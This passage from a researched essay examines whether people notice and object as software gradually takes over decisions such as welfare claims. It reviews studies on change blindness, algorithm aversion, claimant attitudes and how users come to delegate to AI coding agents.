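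People who are not impressed by a gradual trend might respond more strongly to the same trend shown in a different form. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this with 799 participants in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. The idea came partly from Princeton, New Jersey, which has had no dramatic climate disasters. In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, a post about the research, the team explain that the local lake had gone several winters without freezing over, and long-term residents missed the skating.

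Participants read about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. One group then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers had generated both sets of data with the same strength of trend. Both groups then rated how much climate change had affected the town.

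People who saw the lake rated the impact higher than people who saw temperatures, by 0.40 standard deviations (Cohen's d, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). The averages were 7.5 and 6.6 out of 10, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. The result held when the researchers used real records from five lakes.

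Liu and colleagues think the explanation is that a yes-or-no record seems to contain a sudden shift. In a follow-up experiment, they asked participants whether they saw a point where the pattern changed. According to SciComm Bites, 73% of those shown the lake graph did, compared with 56% of those shown the temperature graph. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year of the change. Since the underlying trend was gradual, the researchers call the shift an "illusion".

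The people who reacted more strongly did so partly because they misread the data. Someone who wants the public to see a slow change accurately might hesitate over this, though a person who underrates the change because a temperature curve looks dull also misjudges it. The participants also saw eighty years on one page, which nobody living through a slow change does, so the experiment is about how best to summarise such a change for people who missed it.

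### Slow change in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of slowness. Change blindness is the failure to notice a large change between one view and the next, and psychologists had previously produced it by hiding the moment of change behind a blink, a flash or a cut. *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) describes experiments that produced it without hiding anything. Participants looked at photographs of natural scenes in which one thing changed slowly, such as a chimney that faded from a house over twelve seconds. They missed changes even though they knew something would change and were looking for it.

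| How the photograph changed | Participants found an object that appeared or disappeared | Participants found a change of colour |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 97% | 92% |
| Before and after, with a blank screen of a quarter of a second between | 57% | 41% |
| Gradually, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| No change shown; participants guessed what might change | 16% | 20% |

Gradual changes were far harder to find than instant ones. Gradual colour changes were also harder to find than colour changes made behind a blank screen, but for objects the difference was too small to be reliable. Half-faded objects may have been easier to notice because they look odd, whereas a wall halfway from red to brown looks normal. The size of the altered area did not affect whether people found the change.

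Simons and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they call speculative. People who know that a blank screen is coming realise they will have to remember the original picture, so they study it. People watching a continuous scene assume that any change will catch their eye, so they don't. One woman in a pilot study worked this out for herself. She studied the picture at the start, shut her eyes until the end and then compared the two pictures.

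Results from changes lasting twelve seconds may not apply to changes over twenty years, and the groups were small, with nine to thirteen people each. Over-interpretation is a wider risk with such results, and Simons and Rensink (2005) devoted part of an article to mistaken inferences from change blindness. A person who fails to report a change may still remember something of how things were, and might recall it if asked the right question.

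*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes another set of experiments, on what people count as an instance of something. Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some participants, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to be consistent. Similar shifts occurred when participants judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. As the clear cases became rare, people applied the word to milder ones, which hid part of the decline.

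Software is making more decisions, so the relevant variant is the one in which Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common. The effect reversed, and participants became pickier about what counted as blue. If people treat automation the same way, they will call fewer borderline decisions "automated" as automated decisions multiply. An applicant in 1985 might have thought a computer made the decision when an official approved a form by pressing a button, while an applicant today might think the official made it.

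The term "AI" has changed in a similar way. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of speech recognition, which many people stopped regarding as AI once every phone could do it. The paper relies on examples and does not measure the change. But if it is right, even people with excellent memories would underestimate how much has been automated, because they would count fewer things as automated each year.

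There are two reasons for caution. In one of the dot experiments, Levari and colleagues reduced the blue dots abruptly instead of gradually and the effect persisted, so it depends on how common something is, not on how slowly that changes. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) also point out that research on visual search usually finds the opposite effect. When targets become rare, people grow more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target, and they miss more targets. Nobody has tested which effect occurs when people judge whether a computer made a decision.

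The experimental work closest to politics is *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). In four laboratory studies, participants were given the job of catching cheating. Typically, another person estimated how much money was in a jar, and the participant decided whether to approve the estimate. Participants were more likely to approve inflated estimates when the inflation had grown in small steps than when it arrived all at once. Gino and Bazerman attributed this at least partly to a failure to notice. These participants saw every step and were responsible for checking it, so they are more like an auditor or a legislative committee than a benefits claimant. The result also bears on whether people who approve each step have approved the total.

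The finding needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. In 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after an internal investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in work behind four papers, not including the 2009 one. She denies the misconduct. Related work also points the other way. In four experiments, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (*The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, 2017) found that people were more likely to take a severely corrupt option when it came abruptly than when smaller ones led up to it. They studied people's own conduct, not their approval of someone else's, so both results can be true. But the general claim that small steps lead people further than large ones is less well supported than its popularity suggests.

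### Four points a year

A simple calculation shows how a moving baseline would affect people's perception of automation. Suppose an office at first closes no cases without a human, and the share it closes that way then rises by 4 percentage points a year. Suppose also that people know each year's share, and that the change they feel is the difference between that share and the average of the previous five years.

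| Year | Cases closed without a human | Average of the previous five years | Felt change | Total change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 12% | 2.4% | 9.6 points | 12 points |
| 5 | 20% | 8% | 12 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 40% | 28% | 12 points | 40 points |
| 20 | 80% | 68% | 12 points | 80 points |
| 25 | 100% | 88% | 12 points | 100 points |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 100 points |

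From year 5, the felt change stays at 12 points, however large the total change becomes, because the average of the previous five years equals the share three years ago, and three years of growth at 4 points is 12 points. In general, if the share grows by *r* points a year and people average over the previous *n* years, the felt change settles at *r* × (*n* + 1) / 2. Only a very long memory makes much difference. Someone who averages over the previous twenty years would eventually feel a change of 42 points. Moore and colleagues found that, for weather, the window runs from two to eight years ago. Someone who weighted those years equally would feel a change of 20 points, and rather less if they gave recent years extra weight, as Moore and colleagues found.

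Suppose instead that the office had gone from nothing to 80% in a single year and stopped there. People would feel a change of 80 points in the first year, then 64, 48, 32 and 16 in the next four, and none after that. If the gradual office also stops at 80%, the felt changes add up to 240 points over all the years in both cases, but in the gradual office they never exceed 12 points in any year. If people complain, or newspapers write, only when the felt change is above 15 points, the sudden change would draw complaints or coverage for five years and the gradual one would never draw any.

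The example also shows that people whose baseline shifts can still notice change. If a pollster asked them in year 20 whether software decides more than it used to, they would correctly say yes. They would go wrong only if the pollster asked how much more. A survey that offers just "more", "less" or "about the same" would therefore overstate how well they had noticed the change.

A person who first deals with the office in year 15, when the figure is already 60%, can have seen it rise by at most 20 points by year 20, even if she forgets nothing. She misses the earlier 60-point rise because of generational amnesia. If someone who has been there since the start misses it too, they have forgotten what they saw, which is personal amnesia.

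### Does any of this apply to software?

If people judge the present by the recent past, and software takes over decisions in small steps, people will underestimate how much it has taken over. But the environmental studies rely on conditions that may not hold for a benefits office.

The most obvious difference is that everyone in the counties Moore and colleagues studied felt the temperature every day, whether or not they thought about climate. The people in the example above know what share of cases is automated each year, but almost no real claimant does. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, fewer than one in five people had heard of AI being used in welfare decisions. Someone who never knew that software was involved in a decision has no baseline to shift, so her silence results from concealment.

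This objection is weaker for automation that people meet directly. A traveller sees that a gate has replaced the passport officer, and a customer who rings the bank can tell that no person has answered. Here people's sense of what is normal could shift much as it does with weather. So the argument from environmental change probably applies best to visible automation and rather poorly to hidden scoring and ranking, which may matter more.

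Frequency also differs, because the fading that Moore and colleagues describe comes from exposure year after year, while most people apply for a mortgage or a disability benefit only a few times in their lives. A woman who applied for a mortgage in 2004 and again in 2026 hasn't had small annual steps to get used to. Like the participants who saw two photographs with a blank screen between them, she can compare before and after, and she might notice that a form that returns a decision in ninety seconds has replaced the bank manager who interviewed her in 2004. People with rare contact could notice the change more readily than people with frequent contact, provided they remember the earlier occasion.

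Having fewer fish and birds is a loss to anyone who cares about them, and Moore and colleagues' result is troubling because people's mood still suffered after they stopped commenting. But automation can be an improvement. Dutch students who applied for grants after the computer took over no longer had to worry that an official would see them arrive by car. If students forgot about that official, their shifting baseline hid a gain, and they probably complained too much about the computer.

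A shifting baseline can therefore hide progress as easily as decline. Levari and colleagues make a similar point about people who work to reduce a social problem and can't tell that they have succeeded. In the environmental literature, Soga and Gaston found that younger people held the higher baseline on only 9 of 77 measures. But nearly all the studies come from places where conditions were getting worse, and Soga and Gaston say that researchers have paid little attention to improvement. Showing that a shifting baseline is causing harm would require evidence, comparable to Moore and colleagues' mood scores, that people still suffer from automated decisions after they have stopped remarking on them.

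Age is also a less reliable clue with automation than in ecology, where researchers look for older people who remember more. Older people have lived through more of the change to automation but know less about the technology, as British government figures on awareness of AI by age show. A 75-year-old may remember exactly how the benefits office used to work but have no idea how it works now, while a 20-year-old may know only how it works now. Neither can see the whole change, so finding no difference between them wouldn't mean that both had noticed it.

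Ecologists can check people's memories against bird counts and temperature records, but few offices publish the share of decisions they issue each year without a person looking at the file. Papworth and colleagues' first condition is that the change must be real and on record. For most automated decisions, outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

No published study appears to have measured a shifting baseline for automated decisions, though some have a similar design. For example, *From tools to thieves* (2025) reports 12,000 metaphors for AI that nationally representative samples of Americans supplied each month between May 2023 and August 2024. It shows how people's image of AI changed, but the researchers were not studying whether people thought software was making more decisions than before, and they surveyed different people each month.

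### A study that could settle it

Suppose an office logs, for every decision, whether a person opened the file before the letter went out. Each year for ten years, researchers ask the same 2,000 claimants how many out of 100 decisions like theirs were made by software last year with no person looking, and how many were five years earlier. If the true share follows the example, the right answers in year 10 are 40 and 20.

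A claimant from whom the office has hidden the change might say 5 for both the present and the past, and would say much the same in any year. One whose baseline has shifted would give a reasonable figure for the present but move her estimate of the past towards it, saying perhaps 40 and 32. One who has noticed the change and remembered it would say 40 and 20. The researchers also asked each claimant in year 5, so they can compare her memory with her answer at the time. If she said 20 then and now believes it was 32, she has forgotten her own experience, and the researchers can show this without the office's log. Answers from people who join the panel later would show whether newcomers start from a higher idea of normal.

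Panel members would also need to report each year how satisfied they were and whether they had mentioned the office's decisions to anyone. Their answers would distinguish people who are content from people who are still bothered but have stopped talking about it.

At the end, the researchers could show a random half of the panel the true figures as a rising curve, and show each member of the other half a yearly yes-or-no record of whether a person had looked at that member's file. If Liu and colleagues' result carries over, the second half should think the change larger. People whose baseline had shifted should react to either version, because both put the distant past beside the present. People who never knew what the past was like might also react. The researchers would need the yearly answers to tell these two groups apart, so a single survey with a disclosure at the end would not be enough.

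A quicker version could borrow Moore and colleagues' method and compare two regional offices that both close 60% of cases without a human, one of which reached that level last year and the other ten years ago. If baselines shift, claimants at the office that changed recently should remark on the automation more. This study would take months instead of a decade, but it would not measure any individual's memory, and it would work only where claimants can tell that no human was involved.

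Both designs have practical problems. Asking the same people every year how much software decides will teach them to watch for it, so the researchers would need a fresh sample each year for comparison. Offices would have to share their logs, and some may not want to. The logs may also mislead, since an official who opens a file for four seconds and clicks "confirm" would be recorded as having looked at it.

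## Do people object when they learn that software made the decision?

Psychologists became interested in how people react to decisions made by software because experts so often refused to use statistical formulas that predicted better than they did. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) traces the problem to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared people's forecasts with formulas, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. Researchers later pooled 136 such studies and found that formulas had an average advantage of about 10%, but they had little evidence about why people resisted using them.

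### Two experiments that seemed to disagree

Dietvorst and colleagues used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's preference for human judgement over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm does as well or better. They suspected that people give up on an algorithm once they see it make a mistake, as a driver might stop trusting her satnav after one bad route but forgive herself for the same error.

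To test this, they asked 361 people to play an admissions officer at a business school. Participants saw facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model used the same facts to make its own predictions. One group first made 15 predictions and learned the right answers. Another saw the model's 15 predictions and the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Then everyone chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

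On average, participants in every group would have earned more with the model. Yet people who had watched it work were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues ran four more studies, two of which asked participants to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers, a task on which people made nearly twice the model's error. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both forecasters at work saw the model win. Even they were less likely to bet on it than people who had never watched it. (In one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference was small enough to be chance.)

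Confidence followed the same pattern. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasting results rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 out of 5, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.5. Seeing their own mistakes did not consistently lower people's confidence in themselves, although those mistakes were larger than the model's.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them advice that the answer was 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from other people's estimates, and the rest read that it was other people's average estimate. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm was simply an average. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

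weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

When guessing a person's weight, participants moved 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore have ended at 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with people's. The true weight was 164. Participants also relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm when they forecast the popularity of songs or guessed whether one person would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked researchers in the field to predict the result for attraction, and those researchers predicted the reverse.

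People's preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate. Earlier work hinted at this too, as people seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate. Caseworkers whose judgement software would replace may therefore resist it more than claimants do.

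The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants chose the model more often than they chose a human when they had seen neither one make forecasts. People seem fairly willing to rely on an algorithm they know nothing about, but they lose confidence when they watch it make mistakes.

People affected by automated decisions see a very selective sample of them. Dietvorst's participants saw a fair sample of 15 predictions, but a claimant sees only the decision on her own claim. If the software approves it, she has little reason to ask how the decision was made, but if the software wrongly stops her payment, she may find out a great deal. People who discover a system through its errors will probably be more hostile than either experiment suggests.

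### When people prefer the machine

In *AI aversion or appreciation*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to examine why people sometimes prefer AI and sometimes prefer a human. They proposed that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task does not call for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer a human.

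According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, the studies covered 93 decisions, and coders rated each on both conditions. Where both held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63). These differences are modest. Suppose one person rates a decision by AI, another rates the same decision by a human, and ratings follow a bell curve. AI would get the higher rating in about 58 of 100 pairs where both conditions hold, and the human would get it in about 64 of 100 otherwise.

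The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* separates the four possible combinations. The figures below exclude eight outliers, and a positive number means people preferred AI.

| How the decision seemed to the coders | Average preference | Range that should contain 80% of new results |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, no personal treatment needed | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, personal treatment needed | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
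| AI less capable, no personal treatment needed | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment needed | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |

In the second row, where people think a decision calls for personal treatment, they prefer a human about as strongly when AI seems better at the task as when it seems worse. If this finding is right, better software alone would not win them over. But it rests on only 27 results, the fewest of the four rows.

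The ranges are wide, so even where both conditions hold, a new study could easily find a mild preference for humans. The coders' ratings also stand in for participants' perceptions, which may have differed. The studies cover service robots in hotels, computer-written news and clothing recommendations, but only a few cover decisions by public authorities. Appreciation was weaker for algorithms than for physical robots, and the software in a benefits office has no physical form.

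An average can also obscure divisions in public opinion. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people split about equally when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

### A tax bill, a parole hearing and a scan

Calculating income tax is a nearly ideal task for software. Most people would trust a computer over a clerk to add up income and apply the rates, and would be alarmed if the result depended on who they were. Qin and colleagues' two conditions therefore predict that people will appreciate software here. They don't predict this for a shopkeeper who wants more time to pay because her husband is ill, or who wonders why the tax office chose to investigate her. The office may use the same software for all three tasks, but she wants someone to consider her circumstances.

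With parole, the condition about capability depends on impressions that may be wrong. Meehl found that formulas beat people at predicting parole violations, among other things, but a prisoner may not know or believe this. He will almost certainly think his case calls for personal treatment, because he wants the board to weigh what he has done with the past six years. Someone who lives near the prison and cares only about the risk of another crime might see the decision as a forecast. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives a similar example from hiring, in which a recruiter may regard ranking CVs as impersonal while the applicants consider it very personal.

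MIT Sloan lists skin cancer diagnosis as a task that AI does at least as well as people, but patients hesitate to accept it because they want a diagnosis that takes account of them as individuals. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found more support for AI where it seems to add to human ability, as in medical diagnosis, than where it seems to replace human judgement. Both findings can be true, since a patient may be glad that software marks a suspicious patch for the radiologist but object if software alone decides that she can go home.

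Whether people object depends on which part of the decision they have in mind. An authority that describes its system by the most impersonal part, such as reading an image or adding up income, should expect a friendlier response than one that mentions what is done with the result.

### Decisions made by the state

Welfare claimants who dislike the state's software can't go elsewhere the way bank customers can. Only 21 of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed concern public administration.

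*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports the most relevant experiments, which questioned 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 987 Americans, a fifth of them claiming benefits, read that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide a welfare application. An AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more applicants. Participants rated 36 combinations of speed and error from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). On average, they accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved.

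Claimants' ratings were 5.9 points lower than other people's. In the second experiment, with 1,462 people in Britain, about half of them claiming Universal Credit, the gap was 5.7 points.

Dong and colleagues also asked some claimants and non-claimants to answer as a member of the other group would. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the United States and by 4.2 points in Britain, even though the researchers paid for accurate guesses there. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points in the United States and guessed about right in Britain. The researchers found no sign that non-claimants guessed better if they knew a claimant or had claimed other benefits themselves.

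The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), a press summary of this research, overstates the objection when it refers to "fundamental rejection among those affected". When the British participants considered a program exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, their average rating was 45, slightly in favour of the human, with a standard deviation of 29. The six-point gap between claimants and non-claimants is about a fifth of that standard deviation, so many claimants were keener on AI than many non-claimants.

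Claimants' fear of errors may not explain the gap either. In the third experiment, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs that differed in speed and error rate. Compared with non-claimants, claimants gave about half as much weight to speed and slightly less weight to errors. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise.

The gap is small, but it could mislead a government that relies on polls. Suppose non-claimants rate an AI program at 50 on average, claimants rate it at 44, and a fifth of the public are claimants. A poll of everyone would average 48.8, which ministers would take as roughly neutral. If they asked non-claimants what claimants thought, the non-claimants would say in good faith that claimants probably felt much the same as they did.

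For *Automation scenarios*, Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024) surveyed 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden in autumn 2021 about three invented but realistic uses of software by the state. Respondents rated three statements about each use from 1 to 4. A higher average means a more favourable view, and 2.5 is the midpoint.

| What the software does | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
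|---|---|---|---|
| Scores unemployed people and assigns training and support by score | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| Predicts a child's risk of harm and triggers action such as a home visit | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Matches faces to a database, so that police stop and search people | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

The purpose of the software mattered more than the country. In all three countries, people were least favourable to the sorting of job seekers, which Kaun and colleagues consider the least invasive use. The police scenario included a fairly high rate of false matches and still scored better. In Germany and Sweden, more educated people were more favourable to the police use, and Kaun and colleagues speculate that this is because they don't expect to be stopped by mistake. If so, some people who approve of automated decisions expect them to affect someone else.

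People who trusted institutions such as the government and the courts were generally less favourable to the software, perhaps because they were satisfied with the officials it would replace. But the analysis also controlled for how suitable respondents thought automated decisions were for state administration and other public services. If trust in the state leads people to consider such software suitable, controlling for that opinion would have removed this favourable effect of trust. The result is therefore weak evidence that trusted governments face more resistance.

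Respondents who knew more about their rights over data used in automated decisions tended to be more critical of the child welfare and police scenarios, though this was statistically clear only in some countries. There was no such relationship in the job seeker scenario. Knowing their rights may have made people more critical, or people who were already worried may have looked up their rights.

Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, ran an experiment within an online survey of 2,100 Hungarians, who read about hypothetical decisions on medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and investment. Participants trusted the decision more when they read that a human was involved than when they read that it was automated, except for investment. Automation reduced trust less among participants who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had an open personality. None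 of the decisions concerned state benefits, so the experiment is better evidence of attitudes to technology than to government. In Ludovika University of Public Service's *What do Hungarians think about artificial intelligence* (2025), respondents accepted a role for machine learning in the law but wanted humans to make the final decision.

### What people get, and what they can still control

Some researchers doubt that people care much whether a human or a machine decides. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, argue that earlier experiments often told participants less about the algorithm than about the human, or nothing about how well either performed, so participants relied on their own assumptions.

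Schaap and colleagues therefore gave equal information about both. In their first experiment, 211 people in Britain chose between a human expert and an algorithm to invest part of their income. Each offered an expected return of either 3% or 21%, and each either left the final say to the participant or invested without asking. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer was 3.75, and its difference from the midpoint of 4 could be due to chance. Differences in the algorithm's return explained about 26% of the variation in people's choices, while differences in the control it offered explained about 1%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a real stake of £1, control made no detectable difference.

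Participants slightly preferred a human to an algorithm for picking a romantic match, but they strongly favoured the algorithm, at 5.55 out of 7, when it left them the final say and the human did not. The control that the algorithm offered explained about 15% of the variation in their preferences, and its accuracy explained about 10%.

The investment experiments were an easy test of whether benefits can overcome aversion to software, since few people would turn down a return seven times as large to deal with a person. But they do show that the aversion isn't fixed. Commenting on an earlier study with the same result, Schaap says in Radboud University's *People are open to algorithms if they benefit from them* that objections common in public debate fall away when people face a concrete choice.

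In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests that nominal review, by letting caseworkers make small adjustments, could lead them to accept a system whose results they hardly ever change.

In Schaap and colleagues' experiments, "control" means that the person affected has the final say. At a benefits office, a caseworker or the software has the final say, and the closest thing a claimant has to control is a right of appeal. Dong and colleagues told some of their British participants that rejected applicants could appeal to a public servant. Participants believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on how willing they were to accept AI. Perhaps they thought an appeal months after the payment stopped would come too late, or perhaps they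 had assumed from the start that rejected applicants could appeal.

The gains from automation also go to different people when the state decides. An investor who picks the algorithm gets the higher return herself, but when a benefits office automates, most of the savings on salaries go to taxpayers, while claimants suffer the wrongful rejections. Claimants mainly gain a faster answer, and they gave speed less weight than other people did.

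### What the experiments leave out

All these researchers told their participants that an algorithm was involved, usually in the same sentence that described the decision. Most people in Britain have never heard of AI in welfare decisions, so the experiments show how people would react to something most claimants may never learn. They also measure reactions at only one moment, and people who meet automated decisions year after year may come to mind them less.

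Most of the experiments also compare a human who does everything with a machine that does everything. No benefits office faces that choice in a single month, and the hypothetical office made the change in five steps. Dong and colleagues asked whether a public servant or an AI program should handle an application, which leaves out the steps in between. The Swiss survey by Baumann and colleagues came closer, but it asked only which level of human control people thought best, and someone who prefers the second level may still not object to a move from the second to the third.

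An experiment could test whether people can accept every small change and still reject the overall change. One group would compare the office's first arrangement with its last, and four other groups would each compare two consecutive arrangements. The answer would be yes if the four groups found their changes acceptable and the first group rejected its own.

People may also mind less when they cannot compare the software with a human, though the evidence is mixed. Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI in studies where each participant judged only the human or only the machine than in studies where the same person judged both. A claimant whose office has already automated is in the position of a participant who judged only the machine, because nobody offers her the old arrangement for comparison. However, Logg and colleagues found that people favoured the algorithm's advice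 in both formats, and the studies that Qin and colleagues pooled differ in many other ways.

The hardest thing to infer from these experiments is what a lack of complaints means. If software stops payments to 1,000 people in a month and the office receives six complaints, there are at least three possible explanations.

| Why the office hears so little | Share who know that software decided | Of those, share who object | Of those, share who complain | Complaints |
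|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 10% | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Approval | 100% | 6% | 10% | 6 |
| Indifference | 100% | 60% | 1% | 6 |

The indifferent claimants would prefer a human if asked, but few care enough to write a letter. Claimants who feared annoying the office or thought complaining was useless would produce the same row.

Experiments on aversion and appreciation can help estimate only the share of people who object once they know that software made the decision. Researchers would have to use surveys and office records to estimate the share who know, and hardly any have studied how many of those who object go on to complain. A manager who sees six complaints can't tell which row describes the office, but writing to all 1,000 people to tell them about the software would help. If the newly informed reacted like those who already knew, complaints would rise to 60 in the first row and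 stay at six in the other two.

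## Do people grow used to automated decisions?

A caseworker who approves what software proposes sees it at work every day and can often change how much it does without approval. A claimant whose payment the software stops may deal with the office once in several years, probably doesn't know that software was involved, and has no say in how the office uses it. Researchers have fairly good records of how people in the caseworker's position change with experience. For people in the claimant's position, they have mainly consumer experiments and opinion polls, which seem to contradict each other.

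### People who hand decisions over

Some of the largest records come from programmers. The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Code, a program that does coding work by reading and changing files and running commands. At the time of the study, users had to approve each action unless they turned on full automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions.

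Experienced users also interrupted the program more often. People with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work in response to an instruction), and more experienced people in around 9%. Anthropic suggests that newcomers check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the program run and step in when something goes wrong. At least some people who let the software decide, then, do still intervene. But not every interruption corrects a mistake. The company had its own AI model sort the reasons, and in the largest group (32%) users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% they stopped the program because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they had enough help to carry on alone.

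These figures show that experienced users delegate more, but not that individual users delegate more as they gain experience. Suppose 1,000 people start, and 200 always use automatic approval while 800 never do. If all 200 stay and 500 of the others give up, the share using automatic approval doubles from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their habits. The users in this comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day and was probably not a typical user even at the start.

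The software was also improving. Among Anthropic's staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Some of the extra freedom users gave it could be a sensible response to this improvement.

Experiments can rule out that explanation by keeping the software the same. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, asked 56 people at a Milan university, nearly all of them engineering students, seven questions about short videos. After each question, participants saw an answer they believed came from an AI and rated their trust in it. They then said what they would do with a similar task: reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or hand the task over completely. The researchers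 had prepared the answers in advance, so the AI couldn't get better during the session.

With each successive video, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by a factor of 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.45), or about 3.3 over the six steps from the first video to the seventh. A student with a 10% chance of handing over the whole task at the first video would have a 27% chance at the seventh, with a range of 11% to 51% based on the confidence interval. Trust did not rise in the same way, so participants seem to have become more willing to hand over the task without coming to think better of the AI.

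Chiatti and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, because they didn't design the study to explain it. Participants may have learned the task, become comfortable with the AI or got tired and wanted to finish. Their choices also concerned an imaginary future task and had no consequences for them. Even when they reported high trust, they chose to check the AI's work or do without it 79% of the time.

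Other research suggests that people learn about software more slowly than the evidence warrants. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about pictures with a simulated AI whose accuracy on each task was fixed. Participants revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but roughly half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Someone who should have moved her estimate from 60% to 80% would have moved it to about 70%.

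Participants also carried their expectations from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, even though the task and the AI's accuracy were different. These beliefs were the main influence on whether people accepted the AI's output. If caseworkers learn at a similar pace, they will be slow to notice when a system they have relied on for years gets worse. People who find a chatbot good at writing letters might also expect a benefits office's software to be good at judging claims, but the experiment used only one AI, so it can't confirm this.

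People who grow more comfortable with automated decisions still keep some for themselves. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested software that helps organise a university seminar series, where a badly judged email can offend a famous professor. The software proposes whom to contact and drafts the messages, and the organiser approves or corrects them. If a speaker asks to present by video and no rule covers this, the software stops to ask the organiser, then saves the answer for next time. Ten people used it over two days in a laboratory with simulated speakers, and the researchers also tried it in three real settings.

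Participants became more comfortable handing tasks over to the software and relied on it more, but they still wanted control over unusual cases and actions that depended on context. Some of that comfort was justified, because each correction made the software fit its user better. It is hard to say how much, because there were ten participants and the software was learning at the same time as they were.

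Programmers also keep some decisions for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This division seems reasonable for programmers, but it would be less reassuring in the hypothetical benefits office, where "how" includes the method of ranking files, which determines whose payment is at risk.

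### When approval becomes a reflex

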